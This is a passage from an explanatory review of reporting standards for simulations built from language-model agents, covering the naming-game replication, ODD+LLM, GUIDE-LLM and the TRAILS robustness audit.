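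The reply is more convincing about collective bias than about convergence. Leakage could well explain why agents repeat a successful letter, a habit that contributes much to convergence. It can hardly explain why M beats Q, or why different models favour different letters when there are ten to choose from. A model's ability to describe a game when asked does not prove that it uses this knowledge when it plays. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that anyone can separate the two explanations without strict control over the training data.

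How much this matters depends on the purpose of the simulation. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they do not use the agents as stand-ins for human participants. Models that coordinate because they have read game theory are still coordinating, and that may be worth knowing. The same explanation would be much more damaging to a study of how people form conventions. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is a real problem and mention informal trials with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer. Most models said they had based their choices on the published literature.

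### Eight versions of the same game

Downes and colleagues rebuilt the two-letter game in 2026 to find out how much the outcome depends on details that a second team might get wrong. They picked the original study because it is better documented than usual, with published code, model versions and a full example prompt. They wrote a baseline from their best reading of the paper and seven variants, each with one change, and ran each version 20 times.

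| Version | Share of runs that settled on M | Rounds until 95% of interactions matched |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: outside observer, memory as a table, newest first | 0.35 | 16.1 |
| Memory as sentences | 0.45 | 15.6 |
| Memory as JSON, a data format | 0.30 | 17.6 |
| Oldest interaction first | 0.45 | 19.9 |
| Running score for the whole game | 0.35 | 14.9 |
| Agent addressed as a player | 1.00 | 5.3 |
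| Everyone paired off in each round | 0.55 | 19.4 |
| Random letter after an unreadable reply, with no retry | 0.35 | 15.3 |

In the original study, the model is told to act as an outside observer and consider what Player 1 will do. This instruction is in the main text, but a programmer could easily miss it, since the natural way to write a game is to tell each player that it is playing. When Downes and colleagues told the model it was a player, all 20 runs settled on M, compared with 7 of 20 in the baseline, and they settled about three times as fast. Describing the agents as "prompt-based" is accurate for both versions, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

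The other six variants show very little. With only 20 runs, the 95% interval for the baseline is 0.18 to 0.57, and every version with an outside observer is compatible with a fair coin. The experiment was too small to tell whether the order of the memory matters.

It is also a single case. Downes and colleagues used a different model from the original study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.5. The original result required agents with no initial bias, but the new model chose M 68% of the time in the baseline when its memory was empty. The experiment therefore shows how sensitive this reconstruction is to its instructions, but does not test whether unbiased agents develop a collective bias.

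Downes and colleagues also repeated the test of memories with two mismatches, which had helped explain Llama 3.1's preference. For the baseline, the test pointed to M, but most runs ended on Q. For the agents addressed as players, it pointed to Q, but every run ended on M. They attribute the first discrepancy to chance, which is plausible with 20 runs. Chance cannot account for the second, so this pair of memories is evidently a poor guide to what a population of Claude agents will do.

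#### Differences that remain in the baseline

The baseline also differs slightly from the original prompt. Flint Ashery and colleagues describe the observer's task as forecasting in their main text, but in the prompt in their supplement they ask for advice on which action Player 1 "should play". Downes and colleagues ask for a prediction of which name Player 1 "will" choose. In their player version, the agent chooses for itself, which changes both its role and the question. We can't tell from this experiment which of the two changes made the difference, and none of the eight versions uses the original combination of an observer who gives advice.

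The two teams also gave their agents different amounts of space to reason. The original prompt tells the model to think step by step, but it asks for the answer before the reason, and the program cuts off the reply after six tokens, so the model can't reason in writing before it answers. The rebuilt version allows 1,024 tokens. An entry that mentioned only the instruction to think step by step would mislead readers about the original agents.

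#### Agents without a running model

Some later naming-game agents do not call a language model during the game. With two letters, an interaction has four possible outcomes, so a full memory of five interactions has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible contents. Researchers can ask a model about each one in advance and store the probability of each answer. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses stored probabilities from four models, because live calls would cost too much in large populations that play for up to 100,000 rounds. In a check against live models, the stored probabilities closely reproduced the dynamics.

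Such agents make otherwise infeasible experiments possible. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes one in which all populations above a threshold size settled on the same word if they reached agreement. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. A card should report how often populations below the threshold settled on each word, but repeated runs above it add no information about which word is chosen.

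*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) uses an even simpler agent as a theoretical comparison. If this agent knows both names, it picks one with a fixed probability. All these agents appear in research on language-model populations, so a card should state whether a model was answering while the simulation ran, because a stored table contains only answers to what the researchers asked beforehand.

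### ODD and the missing submodel

Modellers had a standard way to describe agents long before they used language models. The standard, ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details), dates from 2006. According to the guidance in *ODD 2020 Protocol* (2025), its three parts contain seven elements: the model's purpose, its entities and their variables, the order of events, the design concepts, the starting conditions, the input data and the submodels.

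Researchers write down behaviour as equations or rules under Submodels. The rule-based Ana's bargaining fits there in one line, from which someone who had never seen the program could rebuild her exactly. When a language model plays Ana, one line can't specify her bargaining, because her behaviour depends on the prompt, the model and the parser together.

A team can therefore complete an ODD description and still leave out most of what drives its agents. *YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator with 50 ready-made scenarios, from auctions to court trials. The simulator turns plain-language requests into working code and produces an ODD description along the way. According to Downes and colleagues, these descriptions specify the agent types and how they interact, but not which model runs, how the program builds the prompt or how it parses the output.

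Their proposal, ODD+LLM, keeps the seven elements and adds five blocks. The right-hand column below gives entries for the rebuilt naming game's baseline.

| Block | What researchers record | Naming game |
|---|---|---|
| A. Cognitive architecture | Memory, possible actions, tools and communication | The last five interactions; no tools; each agent learns its partner's letter after the choice |
| B. Identity | The persona's source, content and exact wording, and whether it changes | No persona; identical instructions for all 24 agents |
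| C. Inference configuration | For each model: version, provider, access dates and settings | Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Amazon Bedrock, July 20 to August 10, 2026; temperature 0.7 |
| D. Behavioural submodel | For each kind of call: what goes in, how the prompt is put together and how the reply becomes an action | One kind of call, described in the next part |
| E. Validation | Comparison data, number of runs, variation and tests of other wordings | 20 runs per version; seven variants; no human data |

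Block B treats the exact wording of a persona as part of the agent's behaviour, since Ye and colleagues found that the persona's format alone can change how often agents cooperate. Blocks C and D can each be filled in more than once. For example, a simulation that uses one model to play the agents, another to judge them and a third to search their memories needs three records in Block C. The third model is easy to overlook, although it determines what an agent remembers.

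For a simulation with one model and one kind of call, the five blocks have 50 items. That is a lot compared with a single field for agent type, but many of the items take only a few words.

The version entry needs particular care. Downes and colleagues record the model as "us.anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-6" and call this a dated identifier, although it contains no date. The access dates in the next item are a useful safeguard. Block C also includes the system fingerprint, a code that identifies the provider's exact set-up. Bedrock doesn't reveal one, so Downes and colleagues entered "not available", which is more helpful than a blank because readers then know that the researchers looked.

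### One call from inputs to action

Block D follows a single call all the way through. In the baseline of the rebuilt game, it works like this:

1. The program draws two agents at random. For the first, it collects the list of letters, the last five interactions and the points from them.
2. It builds the prompt. Fixed text tells the model that it is observing a coordination game and will predict Player 1's next choice. The letters appear in a random order, and the interactions appear in a table with the newest at the top. If there are none yet, a sentence to that effect replaces the table. The prompt ends by asking which name Player 1 will choose.
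3. The model replies. The parser looks for "CHOICE:" and takes whatever comes next, removes any quotation marks and compares the result with the list of letters. If that fails, it looks for a line that consists of a listed letter and nothing else, starting from the bottom.
4. If the parser still has no letter, the program sends the identical prompt again, up to three times. After that, it picks a letter at random, with equal chances.
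5. The program does the same for the second agent, compares the two letters, awards or deducts the points and adds a row to each agent's memory.

This level of detail lets a reader find problems that a general description would hide. For example, if the model ends its reply with "CHOICE: M.", the published code compares "M." with "M" and treats the reply as unreadable because of the full stop. The same thing happens if the model puts the letter in bold with asterisks. Most readers of a prose description would expect both replies to count as M.

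The flaw hardly matters in this simulation. Downes and colleagues report failures in 0.4% of calls, and the random fallback favours neither letter, unlike a rule that records every unreadable reply as "defect". The low failure rate also explains why removing the retries left the result at exactly 0.35. But another model might use bold type more often, and then many more of the choices would come from the fallback. The failure rate belongs on a card next to the parser, because readers need it to judge whether the retry rule matters.

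### What 28 papers leave open

To find out how much of this information researchers already publish, Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 papers from 2023 to 2026 on simulations ranging from simple games to social networks. For each item, they asked whether someone with only the paper and its linked materials could work out the answer without guessing. An item scored 2 if the answer was clear, 1 if it was partly clear and 0 if the paper and materials gave no information about it.

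Items on how programs build prompts, which they call binding, and how programs turn replies into actions, which they call resolution, received 306 scores. Of these, 236 (77%) were below 2. By the counts in their appendix, 43% of all 306 scores were 0 and another 34% were 1, so 77% is not the share of information that was missing.

Prompts were much better documented than replies: 62% of the binding items scored below 2, compared with 96% of the resolution items. Only 3 of the 28 papers fully specified the parser, and 25 of the 27 papers to which the failure-rate item applied gave no rate. No paper fully specified what happened after a failed reply, so none completely described its main call.

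Papers that drew policy conclusions scored 0.72 out of 2 on the main call, compared with 1.00 for papers that explained a mechanism. This is worrying if it holds up, since policy conclusions need stronger support. However, the policy simulations were also more complicated, and the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

One person did all the scoring with a new scoring system, and nobody checked how often a second person would agree. Some scores look harsh. The original naming-game paper got 0.64 out of 2 for its main call, even though its supplement includes the full prompt and settings and its code is public. Downes and colleagues call the 77% indicative for this reason. The finding that almost no papers report retries or failure rates is probably more reliable, because checking whether a number is missing takes less judgement.

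The review also can't show which omissions matter. The naming-game experiment tested only six of the choices in Block D, and only the observer instruction had a detectable effect. Downes and colleagues have not yet tested whether people who receive a completed ODD+LLM description reconstruct a simulation more accurately. That would be the most useful next experiment, since the case for 50 items depends on the result.

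### Making the configuration file the record

Researchers could avoid much of this paperwork if the program kept the record itself. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) divides a simulation into environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation (hence EASE). The environment includes the rules for what each agent can observe, and the engine determines who acts when and how often. Researchers set all four in text files, and the software, SiliSocS, runs the simulation from those files, so they record the settings that produced the result.

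After each run, SiliSocS saves the final configuration, the random seeds, a log of events, the agents' actions and the evaluation output. A separate study file links these to the question, the hypothesis and the prediction. In the published example, the researchers predict that GPT-4o will write more varied posts than GPT-4o mini, and the file lists the folder for each run. It also includes self-BLEU, a measure of repeated phrases that is not one of the three measures the researchers eventually focused on. The file preserves the original plan, so readers can see this change.

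One of their case studies shows why the record should include the engine. Sarangi and colleagues tested whether agents on a simulated social network do more when an algorithm selects the posts they see. At first it made no difference, and active agents took about 11 actions per period with either an algorithmic or a chronological feed. But the engine allowed only 12 actions, a limit that readers would have had no reason to suspect from the agents' prompts or personas. When the limit was raised to 20, active agents averaged 16.9 actions with one of the two algorithms and 15.6 with the chronological feed, a statistically significant difference.

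They also rebuilt an earlier simulation of echo chambers, where people mostly meet opinions like their own, and changed one component at a time. With GPT-4o mini, agents' beliefs came to resemble their neighbours', with a correlation of 0.41. Replacing the model with Qwen3.5-4B changed the correlation to −0.11. Removing the reminder of their own previous opinion from the GPT-4o mini agents' prompt lowered the correlation to 0.30. Few researchers would think to mention that one line of the prompt under "agent type".

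A configuration file does not guarantee a good simulation. Sarangi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can still write a prompt that gives away the desired result, and the file will record that prompt.

### A summary for readers and a file for machines

The example given by Downes and colleagues suggests that a configuration file is not enough for Block D, although they believe a suitable one can serve as the whole block, with no separate prose. The line "parse_failure: resample_max_3" could mean three attempts in total or three more after the first. The file also describes the observer instruction as "third_person_observer", which could mean an observer who predicts or one who advises. Readers can understand these lines because the appendix also explains each item and includes the full prompt and the parser's code. A configuration file only has a definite meaning together with the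 program that reads it, and that program may no longer run in five years.

Files can also be less exact than they look. The study file from Sarangi and colleagues names its models "gpt4o" and "gpt4omini", without version dates. The saved configuration for each run may have the full names. A person filling in a card would at least see a blank space for the version.

A summary is quick to read, and a social scientist who doesn't program can use it to judge whether the agents suit the question. But researchers usually write it after the work is finished, and it can easily differ from what the code does. The description of the naming-game observer as a forecaster may be such a mismatch.

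*The ODD protocol for describing agent-based and other simulation models* (2020) addresses this problem by recommending a short summary in the journal article, full details in a supplement and references to the relevant parts of the code. The template in Grimm (2020), *Summary ODD*, advises writing the full description first, ideally having others read it, and only then summarising it. For language-model simulations, the program could save the full record automatically, including a few complete prompts with the raw replies, and the researchers could write the card from that record.

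The remaining obstacle is effort. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Siebers and Frantz (2026) note that published models often lack even an ODD description, the usual standard for agent-based models, mainly because of the work involved. They had four language models use one published paper to fill in another reporting form, which has 44 questions about the use of data. The models rarely invented anything, and they agreed more on what the researchers had done than on why. Siebers and Frantz recommend that a person check the result as they would a junior researcher's draft. This approach could also save time on a card, but a model can't extract details that the paper omits, such as a retry rule.

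A card for the original naming game could describe its agents in a few lines:

- 24 agents per population, all the same model, with no persona; exact version listed for each of the four models.
- Each prompt has the letters in random order, the last five interactions and the score. The model is an outside observer and states which letter Player 1 should pick.
- Answer before reason, with a limit of six tokens; temperature 0.5; choice restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each step.
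- Full prompt in the supplement; code in a public archive, with the version number.
- Unreadable replies: the parser, the number of retries, the fallback and the failure rate, which the original researchers would have to supply.

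## Human involvement and the GUIDE-LLM checklist

The 2024 card also has a field called "Humans in the loop". The phrase can refer to people who take part in a simulation, people whose data researchers use to build the agents, people who supervise or edit the models' output, or people who validate the results. Each role affects the result differently, and one study can involve several, so an entry of "yes" is too vague to be useful.

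### Four kinds of human involvement

If a real person plays Ben while a language model plays Ana, whether the chair sells depends partly on how well that person haggles, and perhaps on whether they know that Ana is a model. In some systems, the level of human participation is a setting. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that combine people and agents, an agent under "full automation" cannot ask anyone for help. Under "equal partnership" it can ask users for clarification, feedback or approval, and the program refers medium- and high-risk actions to a human. A third setting involves the human at lower levels of risk. Because "users" can mean either real people or another model playing them, a card for such a system should state which it means.

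Other people contribute only through their data. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three language models the profiles of 340 people who had answered the 2022 General Social Survey, a survey of US residents. Each profile listed age, sex, education, family income, religion and party identification, and the models predicted how each person had answered two questions about vaccines. The respondents never interacted with an agent, but they belong in two places on a card because their data supplied the profiles and their real answers were the standard for judging the predictions. Consent needs more attention when researchers interview people specifically to simulate them.

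Supervision can be light, as in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), another survey simulation. Researchers requested 9,000 outputs and read all 72 that were malformed or had invalid values to check for refusals. They found none, and did not repair or regenerate any response. Editing is a bigger intervention. An assistant who read Ben's remark about the cushion might enter $80 where the parser had recorded $75. That may be the better reading, but the sale then depends on the assistant's judgement as well as the model's reply.

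The nine graduate students who compared transcripts in the 2024 experiment were validators, because they joined after the conversations had ended. Validators can easily become supervisors if researchers use their feedback to improve the system. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of model-written explanations of charts, compared the output of several prompts with expert explanations and kept the prompt that came closest. This is a sensible way to choose a prompt, but a good match with those same explanations would no longer be independent evidence that the prompt works.

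| What people do | What a card should record |
|---|---|
| Take part | Number, role, recruitment and pay; what they knew about the agents; consent to taking part and to any release of transcripts |
| Supply data | Source and number of people; how the original study recruited them; which details went to the model's provider; what uses they consented to |
| Supervise or edit | Number and role; how many outputs they read and changed, and by what rule; whether they knew which condition an output came from |
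| Validate | Number, expertise and recruitment; consent, if they are research participants; how researchers picked the outputs; whether validators worked separately and had any part in building the simulation |

### How GUIDE-LLM came about

GUIDE-LLM, a general checklist for behavioural scientists, covers some of this. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues presented it in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, June 2026). It is for studies in which a language model is an essential part of the research, whether as a tool or as the thing under study, and its scope includes simulated participants.

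The items come from a Delphi study, a structured vote in which experts judge proposals over several rounds and the organisers revise them in between. A core team of ten drafted 29 items. In September and October 2025, 68 experts rated each one from −2 ("strongly exclude") to +2 ("strongly include"). The team deleted the item on environmental impact, the only one with a negative average, and merged six others into related items, which left 22.

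The second round ended in March 2026. The team had recruited 12 more experts to improve the panel's geographical spread, which brought the panel to 80. This time the experts could only vote to include or exclude each item. Inclusion required more than two-thirds of the votes, or at least 54 of 80, and 14 items passed.

| Group | Items, with the share of experts who voted to include them |
|---|---|
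| Scope | Purpose of the model in the study (97.5%); degree of automation (73.8%) |
| Model and system | Name, version and access date (100%); means of access (85.0%); settings and number of runs (93.8%); customisation, such as fine-tuning (83.8%); persistent memory (78.8%) |
| Prompts | Exact prompts (98.8%); system-wide instructions (87.5%) |
| Data and privacy | Handling of personal or sensitive data (75.0%) |
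| Validation and interpretation | Human validation of outputs (85.0%); post-processing (77.5%) |
| Reproducibility | Shared code (85.0%) |
| Competing interests | Funding and other relationships (72.5%) |

The checklist covers the technical details missing from the 2024 card. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) compares GUIDE-LLM with the checklists of three AI conferences, ACL, NeurIPS and AAAI. Only GUIDE-LLM includes the access date, and only it fully covers model versions and prompts. It is weaker than the other three on repeated runs, because researchers can report the number of runs without reporting how much the results varied. None of the four has an item on whether the provider plans to retire the model.

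### Automation and human validation

According to the *GUIDE-LLM* template, researchers completing the item on automation should state whether a person reviewed, edited or approved each output, or whether the outputs went straight into the study. They should also say who did the checking, for example a student assistant, an expert or the lead researcher. If participants saw the model's output, the entry should state whether somebody checked it first.

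Huang and Lee's completed form shows how much this leaves open to interpretation. They write that scripts handled the calls to the models, the parsing and the aggregation, and that they "designed the analysis and reviewed results". The process was clearly mostly automatic, but "reviewed results" could mean reading thousands of individual replies or looking over the final tables.

The item on human validation is much more detailed. Researchers report the number of reviewers, their roles and expertise, and how independently they worked. They also describe how they chose the outputs for review (all, a random sample or particular cases), the rating criteria, how reviewers settled disagreements and any agreement statistics. They state whether they used the feedback only to validate the outputs or also to refine the prompts, which would reveal the problem of reusing the experts' explanations. The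 template has no item on how researchers found their reviewers, although friends from the same laboratory may judge differently from strangers.

GUIDE-LLM does not prescribe a validation method or a minimum standard. Feuerriegel and colleagues point out that checking everything by hand may be impractical in large exploratory projects, and that human judgements can be biased too. This flexibility is reasonable, but "human validation" can mean either that people examined the outputs, as the template describes, or that the outputs were compared with human data. Huang and Lee answered the item by saying they had compared the models' predictions with recorded survey answers, and nothing in their entry suggests that anyone rated the outputs. For a survey simulation, the comparison with real answers is probably the stronger test. A simulation card should have separate lines for human reviewers and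 human comparison data, so that readers don't confuse them.

The item on personal data covers people whose data are used to build the agents. The template recommends stating whether they explicitly consented to analysis with a language model, especially if a company runs the model and may keep the data. In their entry, Huang and Lee report that they used public, de-identified records, sent six demographic attributes to the providers and did not seek an ethics board's review. The entry does not mention consent.

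The GUIDE-LLM checklist has no core item specifically for people who take part in the simulation. The automation item covers whether somebody screens what participants see, and informed consent appears under ethical implications, which is optional.

### The items that missed the threshold

Eight items failed in the second round. Conversation transcripts got 66.2% of the votes, one vote short of passing. The others were potential bias in the model's behaviour (60.0%), ethical implications (56.2%), training-data leakage (56.2%), computational resources (55.0%), reasons for choosing the model (53.8%), comparison with other models or methods (48.8%) and reasons for the design of the prompt (36.2%). Feuerriegel and colleagues kept all eight as optional items in the online version.

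All eight subjects had positive averages in the first round, which suggests that the experts considered them at least somewhat important. Leakage and post-processing had the same average, 0.7, but post-processing then passed with 77.5%. Feuerriegel and colleagues did not formally collect reasons, but several experts told them informally that they had voted for items that apply to most studies, and against those that matter only in some contexts or that other procedures, such as ethics review, already cover. Nearly every study processes its outputs in some way, whereas leakage matters most when a model might recognise the test.

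The vote on ethics is especially hard to interpret because the item changed between rounds. In the first round, an item on informing and debriefing participants averaged 1.1, higher than the item on automation (0.9). The core team then merged this item and one on safeguards against harmful outputs into a general item on ethical implications. Experts who rejected the general item may still have wanted researchers to report what they told participants.

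A consensus minimum like this therefore shows what researchers in many fields are willing to require of everyone, but it is a poor guide to what matters most in one type of study. Leakage was the main objection to the naming game result, and Barrie, who raised that objection with Törnberg, was on the GUIDE-LLM core team. Even so, a paper on the naming game could complete all 14 core items without mentioning leakage.

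Huang and Lee's results are a good reason to treat two more of the optional items, comparison with other models and potential bias, as essential in simulations. In the real survey, 4% of respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.4-mini predicted that nobody would disagree, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would. A researcher who had used only one of these models would not have known that another could err in the opposite direction. The errors also differed between groups, with Claude's predictions off by an average of 1.62 points on a five-point scale for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats.

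Feuerriegel and colleagues report several limits of their method. All the authors served as experts on the panel, and the team offered co-authorship in return for participation. This could have made people more inclined to finish the survey or support the project. To reduce the risk, the team collected votes independently, kept them anonymous and shared no interim voting results between rounds. The second round had no option to abstain, so experts had to vote even on items outside their field. Of the 80 experts, 68 were in North America or Europe, and the 12 who were recruited late did not take part in the first round.

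The most important limit for simulations is probably that the core team wrote all the candidate items and the panel added none. The final checklist has no item on how agents interact with one another because none of the 29 candidates covered this, not because the panel voted against one.

### What interacting agents need in addition

GUIDE-LLM works well for a study that sends a model one question at a time. In a simulation with several agents, one agent's reply can become part of another's prompt, and the checklist has no item for how this happens. It also has no items for the number of agents, which agents can see whose messages, or which agent acts first.

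The item on persistent memory could mislead readers. It refers to models that carry information over from earlier conversations, as some chatbots do. The correct answer for the naming game would be "No", even though the collective bias depended on the memory that the program copied into each prompt.

Readers would get some of this information anyway from the exact prompts and the shared code. Feuerriegel and colleagues developed the checklist mainly for text-only models but expect most items to suit AI agents too. Where printing every prompt is impractical, they accept source code, configuration files or a structured description of the interaction logic. However, readers can't tell from a prompt template with a slot for "recent messages" whose messages go into it. In the sale of the chair, that slot might hold only what Ana and Ben have said aloud, or also Ana's private note about her $78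 floor.

The ODD+LLM blocks from Downes and colleagues cover these details. They include the communication channel between agents and who can see it, whether and in what form the output of one step enters the next, and whether agents act simultaneously, in sequence or asynchronously. They also include what other agents observe when a reply fails. If Ben's offer is unreadable, for example, Ana might see silence, an invented default offer, or nothing until Ben tries again. A team could use GUIDE-LLM to report the model, settings and validation, and add these four items to report the interaction.

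The two forms overlap on prompts and settings, so it would make sense to write those entries once and refer to them. GUIDE-LLM lets researchers point to a section of the paper instead of repeating it.

### Use so far

A short search in December 2026 found no journal that requires GUIDE-LLM. In health research, many journals do require reporting guidelines, according to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026). The online guide *How to use GUIDE-LLM* advises researchers to complete the form during the study, while details such as model versions are still easy to find, and to submit it with the paper as supplementary material.

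The guide links to four completed examples on funding for global health, companies' sustainability, the detection of harmful online content, and gender bias in models' moral judgements, so none appears to be a simulation of interacting agents. Other researchers have begun to use the form. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), for instance, includes it in a study of the models themselves.

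Huang and Lee's form is the closest example the search found, although their simulated respondents answer alone. It fits on about a page because most entries refer to other parts of the paper. In the entry on the model, Huang and Lee acknowledge that the names they used to call the models may point to different versions in future. They also note below the table that their leakage test cannot rule out that the models saw the survey during training.

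According to the same note, they kept the parsed answers from every run but the text of the replies for only some batches, so nobody can check the parser's accuracy on the others. The conversation transcripts item, which fell one vote short, would have been a natural place to report this.

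## Intended use, strength of claims and caveats in the Social Simulation Audit Card

GUIDE-LLM has an item for the purpose of the model, and the 2024 card has a field for the simulation's primary use. Neither has a line for the conclusion that the researchers want to draw. "Studying how people bargain", for instance, would be an acceptable use for a simulation of Ana and Ben, and it would cover all of these sentences:

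- Buyers who point out a flaw may get a lower price, which would be worth testing with real people.
- Publishing sellers' lowest prices brings the average price down because sellers can no longer bluff.
- The marketplace should make sellers publish their lowest prices.

Someone could write any of them after the same 30 runs. The first would do little harm if it were wrong, but a mistake in the last could change what thousands of real sellers earn. Readers can't judge from a list of uses how much evidence to expect, so a card also needs to state the claim itself.

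### Three levels of claim

In their position paper, Ye and colleagues divide claims into three levels. Exploratory probes are meant to find a hypothesis or illustrate a possible outcome. They need only modest evidence, but researchers should still show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. Mechanism claims explain why an outcome arises. To support them, researchers also have to vary how they specify the agents, memory, rules of interaction, environment and measures. Policy and intervention claims need the strongest evidence.

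The required evidence also depends on how open the simulation is and what is at stake. A game with fixed payoffs leaves fewer choices to the researchers than a town where agents talk freely. A result about public health or financial markets can do more damage than one about an everyday subject such as chairs. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) gives the example of Imperial College London's COVID-19 model, which used no language model. Several governments acted quickly on its projections, but according to a critique cited in the paper, the model may have been adequate only for illustration.

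The levels have no numerical thresholds. For example, Ye and colleagues do not specify how many prompts or models are enough for a mechanism claim, so two careful teams could disagree about whether a study supports one.

### One persona in three formats

Ye and colleagues' main evidence that wording matters this much comes from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which two agents play for ten rounds. In any round, an agent that defects alone earns the most. Both agents have the same persona, a strategic participant who wants the highest long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. They wrote this persona in three ways, as two sentences of prose, as four bullet points and as a four-row table, and ran the game 30 times with each.

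GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of their choices when the persona was written in prose and 23.0% when it was written in bullet points. The position paper gives the gap as 76 percentage points. In their larger follow-up, Ye and colleagues put it at 75.2, with a 95% interval from 62.0 to 88.3. A team would therefore have reported that the agents almost always cooperate or that they usually do not, depending on which format it happened to use.

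The table below gives changes in cooperation, in percentage points, when two copies of the same model play each other. "n.s." marks differences that are not statistically significant.

| Model | Persona from prose to bullets | Persona from prose to table | Largest difference between game descriptions | Largest difference between memory formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 (n.s.) | 19.3 | 6.2 |
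| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 (n.s.) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | 9.0 (n.s.) | 13.8 (n.s.) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 (n.s.) |

The position paper gives the first column of figures as about 76, 77, 36 and 1. A team that tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that bullet points are harmless. None of the four models is a current frontier model, and they differ too much to safely guess how a newer one would behave.

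The three personas mean the same thing but are worded slightly differently. The prose version ends with "while staying competitive", whereas the bullet and table versions have a separate entry, "Stay strategic and competitive". This extra emphasis could make agents less cooperative. It can't explain the result for GPT-5.2, which cooperated about 97% of the time with the table. The wording could explain Gemini's result, because its cooperation fell equally with the bullets and the table.

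#### One agent alone and two together

Ye and colleagues also had single agents play four simple programs, including Tit-for-Tat and one that always cooperates. Here GPT-5.2 cooperated least when given the table. Against the program that always cooperates, agents given the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents given the prose. This is the largest difference possible, since defecting against that program earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so agents given the table must have defected in almost every round while those given the prose cooperated. Across the four programs, switching from prose to table changed cooperation by 58.9 points on average, compared with 1.2 when two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other.

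Researchers therefore can't test one agent and assume that a pair will show the same sensitivity. However, each agent in the two-agent game is told in its prompt that the other is a model with the same prompt framing, which might itself encourage cooperation and so affect the comparison.

#### Framing and memory

For the framing test, Ye and colleagues kept the prose persona and the payoffs but described the game in three ways. The standard version labels the choices "cooperate" and "defect". The moral version offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person, and the third presents cooperation as safer but vulnerable. GPT-5.2 cooperated 19.3 points more often with the moral version than with the standard one.

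These figures also imply a difference that isn't among the planned comparisons. If the moral version added 19.3 points, cooperation with the standard version can't have been above 80.7%, but GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the same prose persona in the persona test. Perhaps the reason is a slight difference between the two tests' game descriptions, which few researchers would think to mention. One includes the goal of maximising total points, and the other asks for "a reasonable action".

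The memory test compared tables with sentences, each with and without summary statistics. The effect on GPT-5.2 was small, at most 6.2 points. Gemini's largest difference was more than twice that, but it was not statistically significant because Gemini's runs varied so much. The lack of a significant difference is therefore a poor reason to call a result robust.

One fair objection is that every method is sensitive to something. Survey answers depend on the wording of the question, and rule-based simulations depend on their starting values. Ye and colleagues agree, and reply that other fields have routines for dealing with this. In a multiverse analysis, for example, social scientists repeat their analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices and report how the result changes. This is a good reply, but such routines are harder to apply to text because nobody can list every reasonable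 way to write a persona. An audit can only sample them.

### TRAILS, a list of things to vary

Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS, the Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations, to help researchers choose what to test. A design change alters the simulated situation, while a representation change alters only how that situation is described to the model. The examples below apply the taxonomy's 13 dimensions to the sale of Ana's chair.

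| Kind of change | Dimension | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design, individual agent | Model | A different model family plays Ben |
| | Agent specification | Ben is a dealer instead of a student |
| | Internal state and cognition | Ana keeps a running estimate of Ben's limit |
| | Memory and temporality | Ben remembers only the last two offers |
| Design, interaction | Interaction protocol | Either can speak at any time |
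| | Intervention design | A new marketplace rule arrives halfway through |
| Design, whole system | Environment structure | Ben can see three competing chairs |
| | Population and scale | There are 200 buyers and sellers |
| Representation | Representational format | The persona is in bullet points |
| | Instruction hierarchy | Ana's $78 floor comes at the end of the prompt |
| | Linguistic framing | "Agent A" replaces "Ana" |
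| | Context representation | Earlier offers appear in a table |
| | Interaction sequencing | Ana opens with a different greeting |

Some changes are hard to classify. Turn order, for instance, is given as an example of both interaction protocol and interaction sequencing. In bargaining it surely belongs to the design, since the first offer can influence all the later ones. TRAILS also leaves out measurement, which Ye and colleagues assign to a later stage. A study that depends on a model judge therefore needs a separate check of the judge.

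#### The cost of an audit

A full audit would take many model calls, even for a very small simulation like the Prisoner's Dilemma. One condition takes 600 calls (two agents, ten rounds, 30 runs). Trying two alternatives on each of the 13 dimensions, one at a time, would take 27 conditions including the baseline, or 16,200 calls per model. Trying every combination would take 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, conditions.

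Ye and colleagues answer that weaker claims need smaller audits. They also offer three rules of thumb:

- Start with the choices most likely to affect the claimed mechanism.
- Test several alternatives across a meaningful range, since two prompts are weak evidence.
- Include several model families before making a claim about language-model agents in general.

This makes audits practical, but the first rule relies on researchers knowing where the problems are. Before the experiment, many people would probably have expected moral language to matter more than bullet points. Testing one change at a time can also miss changes that matter only in combination. Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers list what they didn't test so that other teams can test it.

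### The Audit Card's five steps

The Social Simulation Audit Card applies TRAILS to one claim at a time. Ye and colleagues describe five steps:

1. **State the claim.** Researchers record the conclusion, its level and how far they want to generalise it. They also specify what has to survive the audit, which could be the existence of an effect, its direction, or its size within a stated tolerance.
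2. **Map the changes.** For each change, they record whether it affects design or representation and whether it is context-relevant, with reasons.
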